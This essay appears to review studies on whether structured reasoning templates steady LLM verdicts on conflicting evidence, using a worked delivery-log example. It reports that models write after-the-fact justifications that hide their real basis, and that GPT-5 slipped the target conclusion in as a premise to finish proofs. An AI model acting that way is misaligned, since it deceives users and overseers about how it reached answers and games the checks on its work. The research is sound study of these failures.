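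Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for such justifications without editing the models' reasoning. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", comparing film release dates or the locations of places, for example. Exactly one question in each pair had the answer "yes". Fifteen models answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step.

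Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 runs, and in the run that the paper reproduces, it explained that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered "no" in 126 of 200 runs, although the same explanation implies "yes". In the run reproduced for this question, it explained that "south of" had no practical meaning for places on different continents.

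If the reasoning had produced the conclusion, applying one standard to both questions should have given opposite answers. Instead, the model gave the same answer to both and changed the standard. In other pairs, it kept the same answer by changing a fact, such as a film's release date.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as contradictory only if the model was much less accurate on one question than on the other and its errors matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question. By this measure, GPT-4o mini contradicted itself on 13.49% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget on 0.04%, or two pairs. GPT-4o mini's rate stayed between 12.7% and 13.7% at three temperatures, so unusually random sampling did not cause the pattern.

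A rival explanation is that reversing a question might lead the model to recall different facts, and honest reasoning from those facts could then yield contradictory answers. But in 18% of the typical model's contradictory pairs, the argument changed and the facts did not. The researchers could also partly detect the lean in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began, though they call this evidence preliminary. Faulty recall could still explain the roughly half of pairs in which only the facts changed.

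Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of contradictory pairs rose slightly when its thinking budget was increased from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens. The share of questions on which at least one of ten runs gave no clear answer fell from 27.1% to 6.5%. But on some questions where responses with the smaller budget had declined to answer for lack of information, responses with the larger budget contained invented reasons for a "yes" or a "no".

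Other studies also find that models can lean toward an answer before they write their reasoning. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* reports that, on multiple-choice questions, models from three families internally record how likely each choice is to be correct and then write reasoning to match. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that chain-of-thought left the answer unchanged mostly on questions where the model already had a strong belief. A model has no prior belief about when a particular truck reached a warehouse, so its reasoning may matter more in that case.

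A model may have fixed habits about which sources to trust. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how much a source influenced models when its methodology sounded plausible but its statistics were impossible. In every model, the impossible statistics had almost the same influence as valid ones, whether thinking was on or off. The weakness was present before any reasoning, and reasoning did not correct it.

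### What rearranging the reasoning can change

A template can help most when runs diverge because they begin differently. If every run on the delivery file has to start by listing the gate log, the guard's statement and the old note about the clock, no run can argue from the log before mentioning the other two. Iwase and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that a shared beginning would make answers more consistent. In their experiment, however, the model continued from its own finished sentences, whereas a template supplies only headings, which the model can still fill in differently each time.

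If the model is biased towards a conclusion before it writes anything, a template may only change how the justification is organised. A model that is consistently biased towards electronic records could list the conflict, discuss the slow clock under the right heading and still answer "before" on all 20 runs. The flip rate would be zero because the same bias affects every run, and the orderly reasoning would make the answer look more carefully reasoned than it was.

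The investigator can look for such a habit by making a second file that swaps the two accounts, so that the log indicates "after" and the guard says "before". Each file also needs a version in which the note describes the clock as accurate. If the model's verdict matches the log in all four versions, the template's section on weighing the evidence is not affecting the verdict.

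## How a reasoning template is meant to settle a conflict

A free-form prompt on the delivery file leaves open which document to start with, whether to mention the clock note, whether to give weight to "after" and which source to trust. If these choices vary between runs, the verdicts may too. The argument for templates is that the prompt writer can make many of the choices in advance.

### The argument step by step

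A full template has four steps:

1. List all the evidence, so that no run overlooks the guard or the clock note.
2. State the conflicts, so that no run passes over a disagreement in silence.
3. Consider each hypothesis against all the evidence, so that the first one to come up has no head start.
4. Apply one rule for weighing the evidence, so that runs that agree on the first three steps also agree on the verdict.

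Let m be everything the model enters in the first three steps, and let R be the rule. The conclusion is c = R(m). Two runs can reach different conclusions only if their entries differ enough to change what R returns. This reasoning is valid but assumes that the model follows the rule, and it doesn't establish how much the entries vary from run to run.

Listing the evidence has the most obvious benefit, because it makes every run work from the same documents. Suppose that each free-form run has an 80% chance of mentioning each of the three documents, independently of the others. Only 51% of runs would mention all three, so many runs would be working from different evidence. With a list, the model still has to decide what counts as one item. If the rule counts items, the result could depend on whether the model treats the guard's statement as one item or separates hearing the alarm from seeing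 the truck.

A heading for conflicts in the template makes it harder for the model to leave a conflict out of its answer, as DeepSeek-R1 did with the contradictory yarn problem. But the heading doesn't require the model to do anything about the conflict.

The third step is meant to counter early commitment, but it needs a list of hypotheses. If the model writes the list, it may vary between runs. The model might add in one run that the log entry belongs to another truck, and in another that the alarm's clock was wrong. The prompt writer can supply the list instead, but might leave out the true explanation.

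The fourth step probably improves consistency the most, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. A model that follows the rule "believe the electronic record" answers "before" on every run, while a model that follows "believe the eyewitness" answers "after" every time.

### Evidence first, then the answer

The simplest designs cover only the first step. For the delivery case, the prompt might read:

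> Quote each passage in the file that bears on when the truck arrived, and explain what it implies. Then answer "before", "after" or "cannot tell", using only those passages.

Parvez uses a shorter instruction for Chain of Evidences: "Think step-by-step and generate the answer with evidence and explanation." One test question was how many field goals of at least 40 yards the American football player Neil Rackers made. According to the match report, he scored from 52 and 42 yards and hit the upright from 53. With ordinary chain-of-thought the model counted all three kicks, and with an evidence prompt it counted two.

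In a single reply, the evidence may still be a justification for an answer the model was already likely to give. A second design, Evidence to Generate, partly addresses this with two calls. The first produces an answer and the evidence for it. The second usually receives the evidence without the original text, and its answer is final. For questions with several parts, Parvez recommends supplying the original text again. But the same call wrote the first answer and selected the evidence. If it answered "before" and left out the clock note, the second call could not recover the note without the original text.

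On LogiQA, a test of logical reading comprehension, Parvez reports 53.8% accuracy for GPT-4 with Chain of Evidences, compared with 38.6% for ordinary chain-of-thought in an earlier paper. With PaLM-2, another older model, accuracy rose only from 35.0% to 36.4%. Looking more closely at the text can help when the text contains the answer, but the delivery file doesn't contain it. Neither design includes a rule for choosing between sources that disagree.

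### Check for contradiction, then deduce

Contradictory premises need a different template, because weighing is no use when the prompt gives every statement as true:

> List the premises. Decide whether they can all be true together. If they cannot, name the ones that conflict and stop. Otherwise, derive the answer one step at a time.

Any conclusion can be formally derived from contradictory premises (the principle of explosion), so a template has to check for contradictions before it deduces anything. *RULEBREAKERS* (2024) accepts "nothing follows" as the correct response to some problems with inconsistent premises. In one of them, a formally valid step shows that a person called Lív did not catch a bird, although she caught a goose, and the benchmark counts that conclusion as wrong.

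Comparing premises two at a time can miss a contradiction. In the earlier map example, any two of the three statements can be true together, but all three cannot, so the check itself requires some deduction.

Some templates that look similar check the reasoning against the premises instead of checking the premises for contradictions. In *LogicTrack* (2026), each reasoning step must contain premises, an explanation and a derived fact, and a second model checks whether the explanation conflicts with the original premises. This helps catch a model that departs from its material. But if the premises contradict each other, an explanation that relies on one of them will conflict with another, and the checker may flag the reasoning as faulty when the fault is in the input.

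A verification prompt in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares each statement in a chain-of-thought with all the earlier ones. It also has a category for ignoring strong evidence for a different answer. On the delivery file, it could flag a run that answered "before" without mentioning the guard. The check happens after the reasoning is finished, so it can catch a bad run but does not guide the model as it writes.

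Proof by contradiction can make matters worse. *Large Language Models as an Indirect Reasoner* (2024) has the model prove a conclusion by assuming its opposite and reasoning until it reaches a contradiction. This works if the premises are consistent. If they already contradict each other, the model can find that contradiction whatever it assumes, so a model that followed this template perfectly could "prove" whichever conclusion the user asked about.

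### Claim, support and counter-evidence

For conflicting evidence, a template can require the model to argue for a claim and also record what weakens it. Vink and colleagues build on a scheme by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, which divides an argument into six roles. Five of them, applied to the delivery case, might look like this:

- Claim: the truck arrived after the alarm.
- Grounds: the guard says so, and the log entry becomes 21:14 if the clock is twelve minutes slow.
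- Warrant: a clock that ran slow last month still runs slow unless somebody has reset it.
- Qualifier: probably.
- Rebuttal: somebody may have reset the clock since the note.

The sixth role, backing, would support the warrant, for example with evidence that the company rarely services its clocks. The warrant is the most useful entry here because it states an assumption that a free-form answer could easily leave out. In one of Vink and colleagues' examples, a researcher assesses whether a cancer drug that worked in mice will help patients. None of the source documents states that results in mice carry over to people, so the software marks that warrant as inferred and the researcher narrows the claim.

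Writing the warrant down doesn't show whether it is true. Two runs could fill in the same five roles but weigh the rebuttal differently and reach opposite conclusions.

Some templates require an entry for contrary evidence. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several language-model agents look for the causes of faults in driverless mining trucks. Each agent must enter a causal statement that evidence could disprove, along with supporting evidence, at least one piece of counter-evidence, predictions and open questions. If it finds no counter-evidence, it must say so explicitly. Software can verify that the field is filled in, but not whether the entry influenced the verdict.

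On 12 past incidents, the system's top three hypotheses included the faulty file 10 times, compared with 8 for a single agent with the same model and tools. The single agent lacked the requirement to list counter-evidence, but also the specialised agents and the separate ranking of hypotheses, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that requirement. Seegers and colleagues add that the two-incident gap may only be variation between runs.

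Besides prescribing fields, they prevented early commitment by withholding information. In early trials, a single agent tended to adopt whatever cause the person reporting the fault had suggested, so the final system gives that suggestion to only one agent. In one incident, all three of the single agent's hypotheses followed the reporter's mistaken theory, while an agent that had never seen the theory found the actual mechanism. An investigator could do something similar by removing a colleague's opinion from the file before asking for a verdict.

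### The ACH matrix

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) covers all four steps of the argument for templates. It comes from the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, collected articles that he had written for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* explains the method in eight steps:

1. Identify the possible hypotheses.
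2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each, including assumptions and missing evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item, and mark each cell as consistent, inconsistent or not applicable.
4. Reconsider the hypotheses and delete evidence that does not help to distinguish between them.
5. Rank the hypotheses, trying to disprove them rather than confirm them.
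6. Test how far the ranking depends on a few critical items.
7. Report the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses.
8. Name future observations that would change the assessment.

In step 3, the analyst works across the rows, comparing one item with every hypothesis before moving to the next. This is supposed to stop the analyst from building a case for a favourite. Step 5 has the distinctive rule that the hypothesis with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the most likely. Heuer's reason is that the same evidence often supports several hypotheses. For example, a high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness it is, because many illnesses cause one.

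Dhami et al. (2019) describe Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) as an attempt to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Developers have begun to use ACH with language models. *Before the Action* (2026), for instance, includes an ACH instruction among its methods for generating hypotheses.

Unlike the other designs, ACH has an explicit decision rule, but Heuer did not intend analysts to apply it mechanically. He calls the count only a rough ranking and writes, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." A prompt that returns the lowest-scoring hypothesis is stricter than the original method. It gains consistency by removing the final judgment, which Heuer thought essential.

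### ACH on the delivery case

With C for consistent, I for inconsistent and N for neutral, a reasonable matrix for the delivery file is:

| Evidence | Truck came before the alarm | Truck came after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Gate log shows 21:02 | C | I |
| Guard says it came after the alarm | I | C |
| Note says the clock ran twelve minutes slow | I | C |
| Driver's phone record is missing | N | N |
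| Number of inconsistencies | 2 | 1 |

"After" wins because it has one item against it and "before" has two. The sixth step is to check how secure that result is. If the model rates the old clock note as neutral, each hypothesis has one item against it and they tie. If it also discounts the guard, "before" has nothing against it and wins.

There is a good case for rating the note as neutral. Heuer suggests asking how probable each item would be if the hypothesis were true. The note dates from last month, so it would presumably exist whether the truck came before or after the alarm. On its own it favours neither hypothesis, and it matters only because it changes the meaning of the log entry. A model would get a tie if it applied Heuer's question strictly, but "after" if it asked more loosely whether the note "fits" each hypothesis.

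The matrix has no natural place to record that one item changes the meaning of another. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, criticise ACH for not defining consistency and not explaining how to divide evidence into items or treat items that depend on each other. They cite an earlier experiment in which people using ACH tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent.

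A probability calculation can combine the log and the note. Let s be the probability that the clock is still twelve minutes slow and g the probability that the guard is right. If the truck was equally likely to arrive at 21:02 or 21:14 before we consider either source, and errors in the two sources are independent, then

odds of "after" = s/(1 − s) × g/(1 − g)

If g is 70%, the probability of "after" is 37% when s is 20%, 70% when s is 50% and 90% when s is 80%. The verdict depends heavily on s, and the file contains no good estimate of s. A reader can't see this from a score of two to one unless the model also carries out step 6.

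Finer ratings don't remove the problem. Karvetski and Mandel used a scoring scheme, modelled on a common ACH program, that adjusts each inconsistency for the item's credibility and relevance. An "inconsistent" item scores 1 point against a hypothesis if both are medium and 2 if both are high. A "very inconsistent" item scores 2 and 4 for the same levels. Suppose the guard and the note each score 1 against "before". Then "after" wins if the log scores 1 against it, the two hypotheses tie if the log scores 2, and "before" wins if the log scores 4. Each item counts against the same hypothesis in all three cases, so the result depends only on the log's score.

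The rule is therefore fixed, but the ratings are not. Suppose that the model always counts the log against "after", counts the note against "before" on 70% of runs and otherwise rates it neutral, and counts the guard on 90% of runs, independently of the note. It follows the simple counting rule perfectly and answers "cannot tell" when there is a tie. The results would be:

| Ratings | Verdict | Share of runs |
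|---|---|---|
| Both the note and the guard count | After | 63% |
| Only one of them counts | Cannot tell | 34% |
| Neither counts | Before | 3% |

The flip rate is 1 − (0.63² + 0.34² + 0.03²), or 49%, slightly higher than the 44% for the free-form runs that split 14–6 in the earlier example. The template has moved the variation from the argument to the cells, where a reader who looks only at the orderly layout may miss it.

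The prompt writer could also set the ratings. An instruction to treat a recorded fault as current unless the file mentions a repair would make the model count the note on every run, and the flip rate would fall to 18%. But that instruction practically decides the case. If somebody had reset the clock without recording it, the model would give the wrong answer more consistently.

Vink and colleagues' software uses a similar matrix differently. A language model rates each item of evidence as supporting or attacking each claim, and the user can change a rating or set an item aside to see the effect. In their example, an analyst compares the claims that the United States can and cannot close its shortage of rare-earth magnets within five years. The analyst finds that the evidence does not distinguish between them, because much of it describes conditions that both claims share. A template that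 always chooses one claim would hide this valid result.

### Tests of ACH on people

Intelligence agencies adopted ACH long before anybody used it with language models, so researchers have tested whether it helps people. In a January 2000 paper, Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, compared the method with less formal approaches and found significant advantages, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2006). Later controlled experiments have been much less favourable.

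*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) summarises a randomised trial that Dhami, Mandel and others published in 2018. Fifty British intelligence analysts estimated the probability that a detained man belonged to each of four fictional tribes. They knew the size of each tribe, how common 12 characteristics were in it, such as speaking a certain language, and which of these the man had. Half had just completed ACH training and had to use the method. The others had not yet had the training and could work as they liked, though their instructions asked them to consider every hypothesis and explain why they rejected the alternatives.

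If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, the standard answer from probability theory is 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. The ACH group's estimates were off by an average of 26 percentage points and the control group's by 21. Both groups' probabilities added up to far more than 100%, averaging 177% for the ACH group and 154% for the control group. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant. After the researchers adjusted the estimates to total 100%, the two groups were about equally accurate.

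ACH did make analysts much better at judging which characteristics were informative. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with the correct values, compared with 0.17 in the control group. But their final probabilities were no more accurate. The row-by-row comparison may work reasonably well even if the step from the matrix to a conclusion does not.

The trial is an imperfect test of structure against no structure because many people in both groups used similar methods. Dhami and colleagues report that 80% of the control group arranged the information in an ACH-style matrix without being told to, while most analysts in the ACH group did not rely only on inconsistent evidence when judging likelihood. The experiment therefore compared being trained and told to use ACH with being left to choose a method.

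Karvetski and Mandel designed their 2020 experiment to meet a possible objection from defenders of ACH, that real intelligence rarely comes with exact percentages. They recruited 227 Canadian university graduates online and asked them to judge whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case had a background check result, such as "likely a street artist", and statements from two informants of differing reliability. In one case, the check and a source of unknown reliability pointed to a street artist, while a completely reliable informant pointed to a gang member. This case is much closer to the delivery file than the tribes are.

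There was no objectively correct probability, so the researchers measured several kinds of consistency. The most relevant one here used pairs of cases with identical evidence but the two hypotheses swapped. Someone who gave "gang member" 70% in the first case should give "street artist" 70% in the second. On average, participants' answers were off by 22 percentage points with ACH and 18 without it (p = 0.051). Participants were slightly less consistent with ACH, but the difference is small and just misses the usual threshold for significance. The safer reading is that the template did not noticeably improve consistency.

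The method did not help on the other measures either. Across both groups, participants chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable only 74% of the time. Both groups' estimates were also much too close to 50% when compared with a calculation like the one above, based on each participant's own interpretation of terms such as "likely". People who used ACH also gave weight to uninformative evidence. A source with a 50% chance of being right should not have affected the scores, but on average it had about 32% of the effect of a source that was certain to be right.

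The 2020 experiment can fairly be criticised because its participants were not analysts and had seen only a single slide about the method before they started. That criticism doesn't apply to the 2018 trial, whose ACH group had completed their organisation's course. The two groups' rankings of the hypotheses in that trial matched the correct one about equally well, with average correlations of 0.29 and 0.24. This weakens the defence that ACH is supposed to rank hypotheses and not to produce probabilities.

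Heuer's strongest remaining argument is that the matrix leaves an audit trail that shows other people what the analyst considered. Neither experiment tested whether this trail helped a reviewer find mistakes. It could be worth having even if ACH doesn't improve the first verdict, as long as the matrix records the analyst's actual reasons.

### Why a model might respond differently

Heuer recommends writing the matrix down mainly because most people cannot hold several hypotheses in mind and compare each with every piece of evidence. A language model has the whole file in its input and can refer back to any part of it, so it may need less help with memory. ACH would then be even less useful to it than to people. But writing out the cells puts each comparison into the text from which the model generates its verdict, which might help in a way that has no close human equivalent.

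People also find the procedure laborious. Karvetski and Mandel suggest that its many steps may distract people from the case. Dhami and colleagues describe an experiment with law students in which only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix at all. Tedium doesn't stop a model from filling in 40 cells, so a model may follow the procedure more fully than people do, although Ugare and Chandra's agents sometimes skipped steps that their template required.

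The layout could also affect people and language models differently. Dhami and colleagues gave 161 students and staff at a British university the same kind of evidence as a paragraph, as an ACH matrix, or as a matrix with the hypotheses in rows. Only the last format reduced confirmation bias. One of their explanations is that people's eyes move more easily from side to side than up and down. This explanation does not apply to a language model, which reads a text table as a sequence of tokens. Turning the matrix could still matter because it changes the order in which the model fills in the cells. If the model completes the whole "before" row first, it will have written a full case for that hypothesis by the time it considers "after".

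Other weaknesses come from the method itself and would affect any user, human or machine. It leaves "consistent" undefined, counts related items separately and ignores the strength of supporting evidence. A model's initial preference for one answer can also bias its ratings.

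## Experiments on whether templates steady the conclusion

The third premise is that prescribing the steps makes conclusions agree more often when everything else stays the same. To test it directly, an experimenter would run a free-form prompt and a reasoning template many times each, on clean and contradictory versions of the same files. None of the seven experiments in this table does that:

| Experiment | Conditions it covers | What it measures |
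|---|---|---|
| Logic proofs in one stage or two | Two structured prompts, nearly all clean input | Agreement between runs, accuracy |
| Car wash puzzle, short prompts | Template and no template, clean input | Right answers in repeated runs |
| Car wash puzzle, long prompt | Template only, clean input | Right answers in repeated runs |
| Hypotheses from incomplete files | Free-form and structured, fragmentary input | Quality |
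| Diagnosis with tests still to request | Free-form and structured, fragmentary input | Accuracy |
| Search results that may disagree | Short prompt, template and trained structure, a mix of clean and defective input | Quality |
| Rule puzzles | Trained and untrained models, clean and contradictory input | Accuracy |

The evidence for the third premise is indirect because the experiments that repeat identical prompts include almost no contradictory inputs, and those with defective inputs measure the quality of the answers rather than whether they agree with each other.

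### Two stages instead of one

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model had to say whether a conclusion was true, false or uncertain given some premises, and to back up "true" or "false" with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

With one prompt, the model translated the premises into Lean and wrote the proof in a single reply. With the other, it wrote only the translation, and then a second request told it to prove the conclusion without changing that translation. The two-stage design resembles a template that makes the model list all the evidence before weighing it.

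Kim and colleagues ran each version three times at temperature 1. The table gives the share of problems on which all three answers matched:

| Problem set | Model | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (203 problems) | GPT-5 | 93.6% | 71.9% |
| FOLIO | DeepSeek-R1 | 92.1% | 68.3% |
| Multi-LogiEval (100 problems) | GPT-5 | 82.0% | 61.0% |
| Multi-LogiEval | DeepSeek-R1 | 83.0% | 64.6% |

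When three runs split 2–1, two of the three pairs disagree. GPT-5's flip rate on FOLIO was therefore between 4.3% and 6.4% with one stage, and between 18.7% and 28.1% with two.

Kim and colleagues trace the drop to the translation stage. One premise was "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts". In one run, the model translated it as a statement about at least one person, and in another as a statement about everyone. A conclusion that follows from the second translation may not follow from the first. A model that writes everything in one reply can fit its translation to the proof and revise both if the proof fails, but with two stages it must use its first translation. The ACH matrix had the same weakness in the delivery case, where the verdict depended on how the model happened to fill in the cells.

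GPT-5 also broke the rule against changing the translation. In 107 of 909 two-stage runs, it added premises, most often the conclusion it was supposed to prove. It added premises on 88 problems, and on 73 of them it did so in only some runs. It tended to do this after failed attempts at a proof. These additions probably caused some of the disagreement, although GPT-5 sometimes added the conclusion as a premise and still answered "uncertain".

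Accuracy fell too. Among the answers that compiled, GPT-5 was right on 85% of the FOLIO problems with one stage and 70% with two.

The prompts differed in their examples as well as in the number of stages. The one-stage prompt included a worked example in which the right answer was "uncertain", while the second request in the two-stage version showed only a successful proof. Fewer of the two-stage answers compiled (82% against 98% for GPT-5 on FOLIO), which may also have lowered the agreement. Both versions prescribe steps, so the experiment doesn't show how a template compares with free-form reasoning. It is still a good counterexample to the idea that prescribing more structure always makes conclusions more consistent.

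FOLIO also accidentally contains seven problems with contradictory premises. In one story, the premises state both that James works in the lab and that he does not. These problems mattered in a different condition, where the prompt told the model to prove the answer it was given or report failure. The given answer was "true" in one request and "false" in another. If the premises are consistent and the translation is faithful, at most one of the two proofs can succeed.

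With the plainer version of this prompt, each model proved both answers, "true" and "false", on seven FOLIO problems. These seven had contradictory premises, from which any conclusion can be proved (the principle of explosion), and they were among eight problems that Kim and colleagues removed for faulty data. Kim and colleagues also tried a version with a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. Across both models and both versions, there were 28 cases on the removed problems where a model proved both answers, and in 21 of them both proofs succeeded in all three runs. In those 21 cases, a user who asked for a proof of only one answer would have got it every time, whichever answer they chose.

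### The car wash puzzle

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The template was STAR, which comes from job interview coaching and has the model write down the situation, task, action and result.

Each prompt ran 20 times at temperature 0.7. The study reports only the number of right answers, but we can work out the flip rate if we assume that every other answer was "walk":

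| Prompt | Right answers | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Role ("expert advisor") | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Role and facts about the user | 6 of 20 | 44% |
| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 | 27% |
| Role, STAR and facts | 19 of 20 | 10% |
| Role, STAR, facts and retrieved background | 20 of 20 | 0% |

Adding STAR to the role raised accuracy from 0% to 85% and the flip rate from 0% to 27%. The model had been consistently wrong, and its answers varied more with the template because most, but not all, were now right. The template would look harmful if judged by flip rate alone.

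The remaining variation depended on one line, the "task" entry. It was about the car, such as getting it to the car wash, in all 17 right answers and about the person in the three wrong ones. The prompt writer could remove this variation by filling in the task, but that would practically give the model the answer.

The study did not test "think step by step", so we don't know whether STAR's particular steps mattered or whether any written reasoning would have helped. In the "facts about the user" row, the prompt stated that the car was parked in the driveway at home, yet the model still got the answer wrong in 14 of 20 runs. Giving the model the relevant fact helped much less than making it state the goal.

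Wrong answers were harder to correct when the model had used the STAR template, but the counts are small. After a follow-up message, the model corrected two of the four wrong answers written with STAR and 53 of the 54 written without it.

The errors were also not comparable, because the templated ones came from the few runs that went wrong despite the template and may have been unusually hard to correct. The follow-up message gave away the answer by asking how the car would get washed if its owner walked. A fairer test would start both kinds of reply from the same mistake and then ask something neutral, such as "Are you sure?"

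### The same template in a longer prompt

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, repeated the puzzle on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With STAR in a 10-line prompt, the model answered correctly in all 20 runs of one batch and all 100 of a second. Jo then put the same four steps into the system prompt of an interview coaching app, which was more than 60 lines long. The model answered correctly in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

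Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In a separate manual test, the model opened its reply with "Short answer: Walk." It then went through the STAR steps, noted that the car had to be driven there, and ended by recommending driving. A JSON object with the verdict field first also makes the model answer before it reasons.

The repeated runs support this explanation only in part. If the model had usually reasoned well after a hasty answer, most replies would have mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. With the first profile none of the 20 did, and with the second only seven did. The long prompt also limited most answers to 30–60 words, hardly enough for four steps of reasoning. Similarly, Li, Shi and Li told models to check their old reasoning but gave them no room to write the check. The word limit could therefore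 have weakened STAR even without an instruction to answer first.

Jo did not remove these instructions one at a time or move STAR to a different place in the prompt, so the cause remains uncertain. Jo also did not test Sonnet 4.6 without STAR. The newer model might have solved the puzzle without it, in which case the template contributed little to the improvement from 85% to 100%. Sonnet's extended thinking was also off. With it on, the model could reason before writing its "short answer", and the order of the visible text might matter less.

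Even so, a template that works in a short test prompt may stop working when pasted into an existing prompt. Jo corrects the earlier study on this point, since that study's 10-line prompt was never the one the app used.

The puzzle contains no contradiction. At most it leaves out the car's location, which is easy to infer by common sense. Both studies therefore cover only clean input. The delivery case is harder in a way they don't test, because common sense isn't enough to work out whether somebody reset the gate clock.

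### Analytic techniques on incomplete evidence

HypoArena, the benchmark in *Before the Action*, is closer to an investigator's work. It has 988 cases from six fields, including accident investigation, computer outages and biomedical research. The cases come from finished reports and papers with the conclusions removed. A model had to use the remaining facts to propose hypotheses worth investigating.

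Fifteen models attempted every case in two ways. In one, the model wrote its hypotheses in a single pass. In the other, it chose from 12 intelligence analysis techniques, such as analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), structured brainstorming and building a chronology, and applied them in sequence before writing its final hypotheses. A judge model then compared pairs of submissions on qualities such as breadth and grounding in the evidence. The researchers turned these judgments into ratings with an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties.

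The techniques improved nine of the 15 models and made six worse. Eight models changed by less than 10 points, while Kimi K2.5 gained 88 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost nearly 60. The best and worst entries were about 345 points apart. A model's performance without the techniques did not predict whether it would benefit from them.

The averages don't show how widely the results differed between fields. In accident investigation, 12 of the 15 models did better with the techniques, and Kimi K2.5 gained 193 points. In biomedical research, only two did better. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 75–129 points in each of the three scientific fields but only 9–18 in the other fields.

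One possible reason is that the scientific cases required a single hypothesis, whereas the others allowed any number. Techniques that generate alternatives are more useful when the answer can include them. But the fields differ in many other ways, and the judge model's rankings matched those of human experts least well in biomedicine. The result for accidents is the most relevant to somebody investigating a delivery, and it is encouraging about quality.

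The researchers describe one way the techniques can backfire, which they call candidate compression. In several of the logs they read, the model worked out a range of plausible explanations but submitted only a few. On the delivery file, for example, a model might consider that the gate clock was slow, that the alarm's clock was wrong, and that the log entry belonged to another truck, and then submit only the first explanation.

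This observation comes from reading logs, without a count of how often the behavior occurred or a test of whether it caused the losses. The behavior could make runs agree more than the model's analysis justified, if the model always kept the same explanation, or disagree despite the same analysis, if it kept a different one each time. Repeated runs on the same case could distinguish between these effects, but the comparison of techniques covers only quality.

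### When a program enforces the structure

A template relies on the model to follow it, whereas *Graph of States* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to control some of the steps. The system breaks a diagnosis into levels, from general hypotheses to specific ones, and records which evidence supports or refutes each. The program directs the model to investigate the leading hypothesis, and lets it go into more detail only if that hypothesis has enough supporting evidence and a clear lead over the next one. If new evidence rules out a general hypothesis, the program deletes everything that depended on it.

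In the delivery case, the general hypothesis might be that the truck came after the alarm, and the specific one might be that nobody had reset the slow clock. If the phone record showed the truck inside the warehouse at 21:03, the program would demote the general hypothesis and delete the specific one, which depended on it. A model reasoning in plain text might keep producing arguments for the specific hypothesis.

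Luo and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5.1 on 138 medical cases. The model started with only the symptoms and had to request test results. When graded by a judge model, the full system named the exact disease in 31.9% of cases, compared with 21.0% for ordinary chain-of-thought and 23.2% for the best of eight alternatives. When a human expert graded the answers, the figures were 39.9% for the full system and 24.6% for chain-of-thought. On 150 computer failures at Lenovo, the system found the exact cause 70.7% of the time, compared with 26.7% for chain-of-thought.

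One variant, which comes close to a reasoning template, kept the hypotheses, the evidence and the links between them as structured text, without the explicit graph. It was right in 25 of the 138 medical cases (18.1%), while chain-of-thought was right in 29. That difference is well within chance, so the structured text gave no detectable advantage over free-form reasoning.

This is some evidence that the benefit came from enforcing the structure, since a refuted hypothesis can't disappear unnoticed from a graph that a program maintains. But Luo and colleagues made the text variant by removing a part from a system designed around it, so a text template designed to stand alone might do better. They also measured accuracy, not agreement between runs, and a program with fixed rules doesn't guarantee agreement because the model still supplies the confidence scores the rules use.

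### Prompted structure and trained structure

Instead of describing the steps in the prompt, developers can train a model to follow them. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *From Evidence to Judgment*, using questions that each came with a set of web documents. In some sets the documents agreed, in some they conflicted, and in some they did not contain the answer, so the model was supposed to refuse.

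The structure had three stages. The model judged whether each document supported an answer, classified the conflict, for example as outdated information or a difference of opinion, and then answered with citations or refused. The researchers trained four small and fairly old models, with 7–32 billion parameters, on several hundred worked examples. They tested the trained and untrained versions on 736 new questions. One prompt described the whole procedure in 1,965 words, and another had 40 words and did not mention the procedure.

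The refusal score in the table is F1, which combines the precision and recall of a model's refusals and is 1 for a perfect model. Factual grounding is the share of claims that an appropriate document supports and the answer cites. Each range covers the four models:

| Measure | Untrained, 40-word prompt | Untrained, 1,965-word prompt | Trained, both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal score | 0–0.03 | 0.26–0.43 | 0.83–0.93 |
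| Factual grounding | 0.03–0.11 | 0.62–0.85 | 0.79–0.86 |
| Adopts the right answer | 0.70–0.77 | 0.56–0.73 | 0.63–0.75 |

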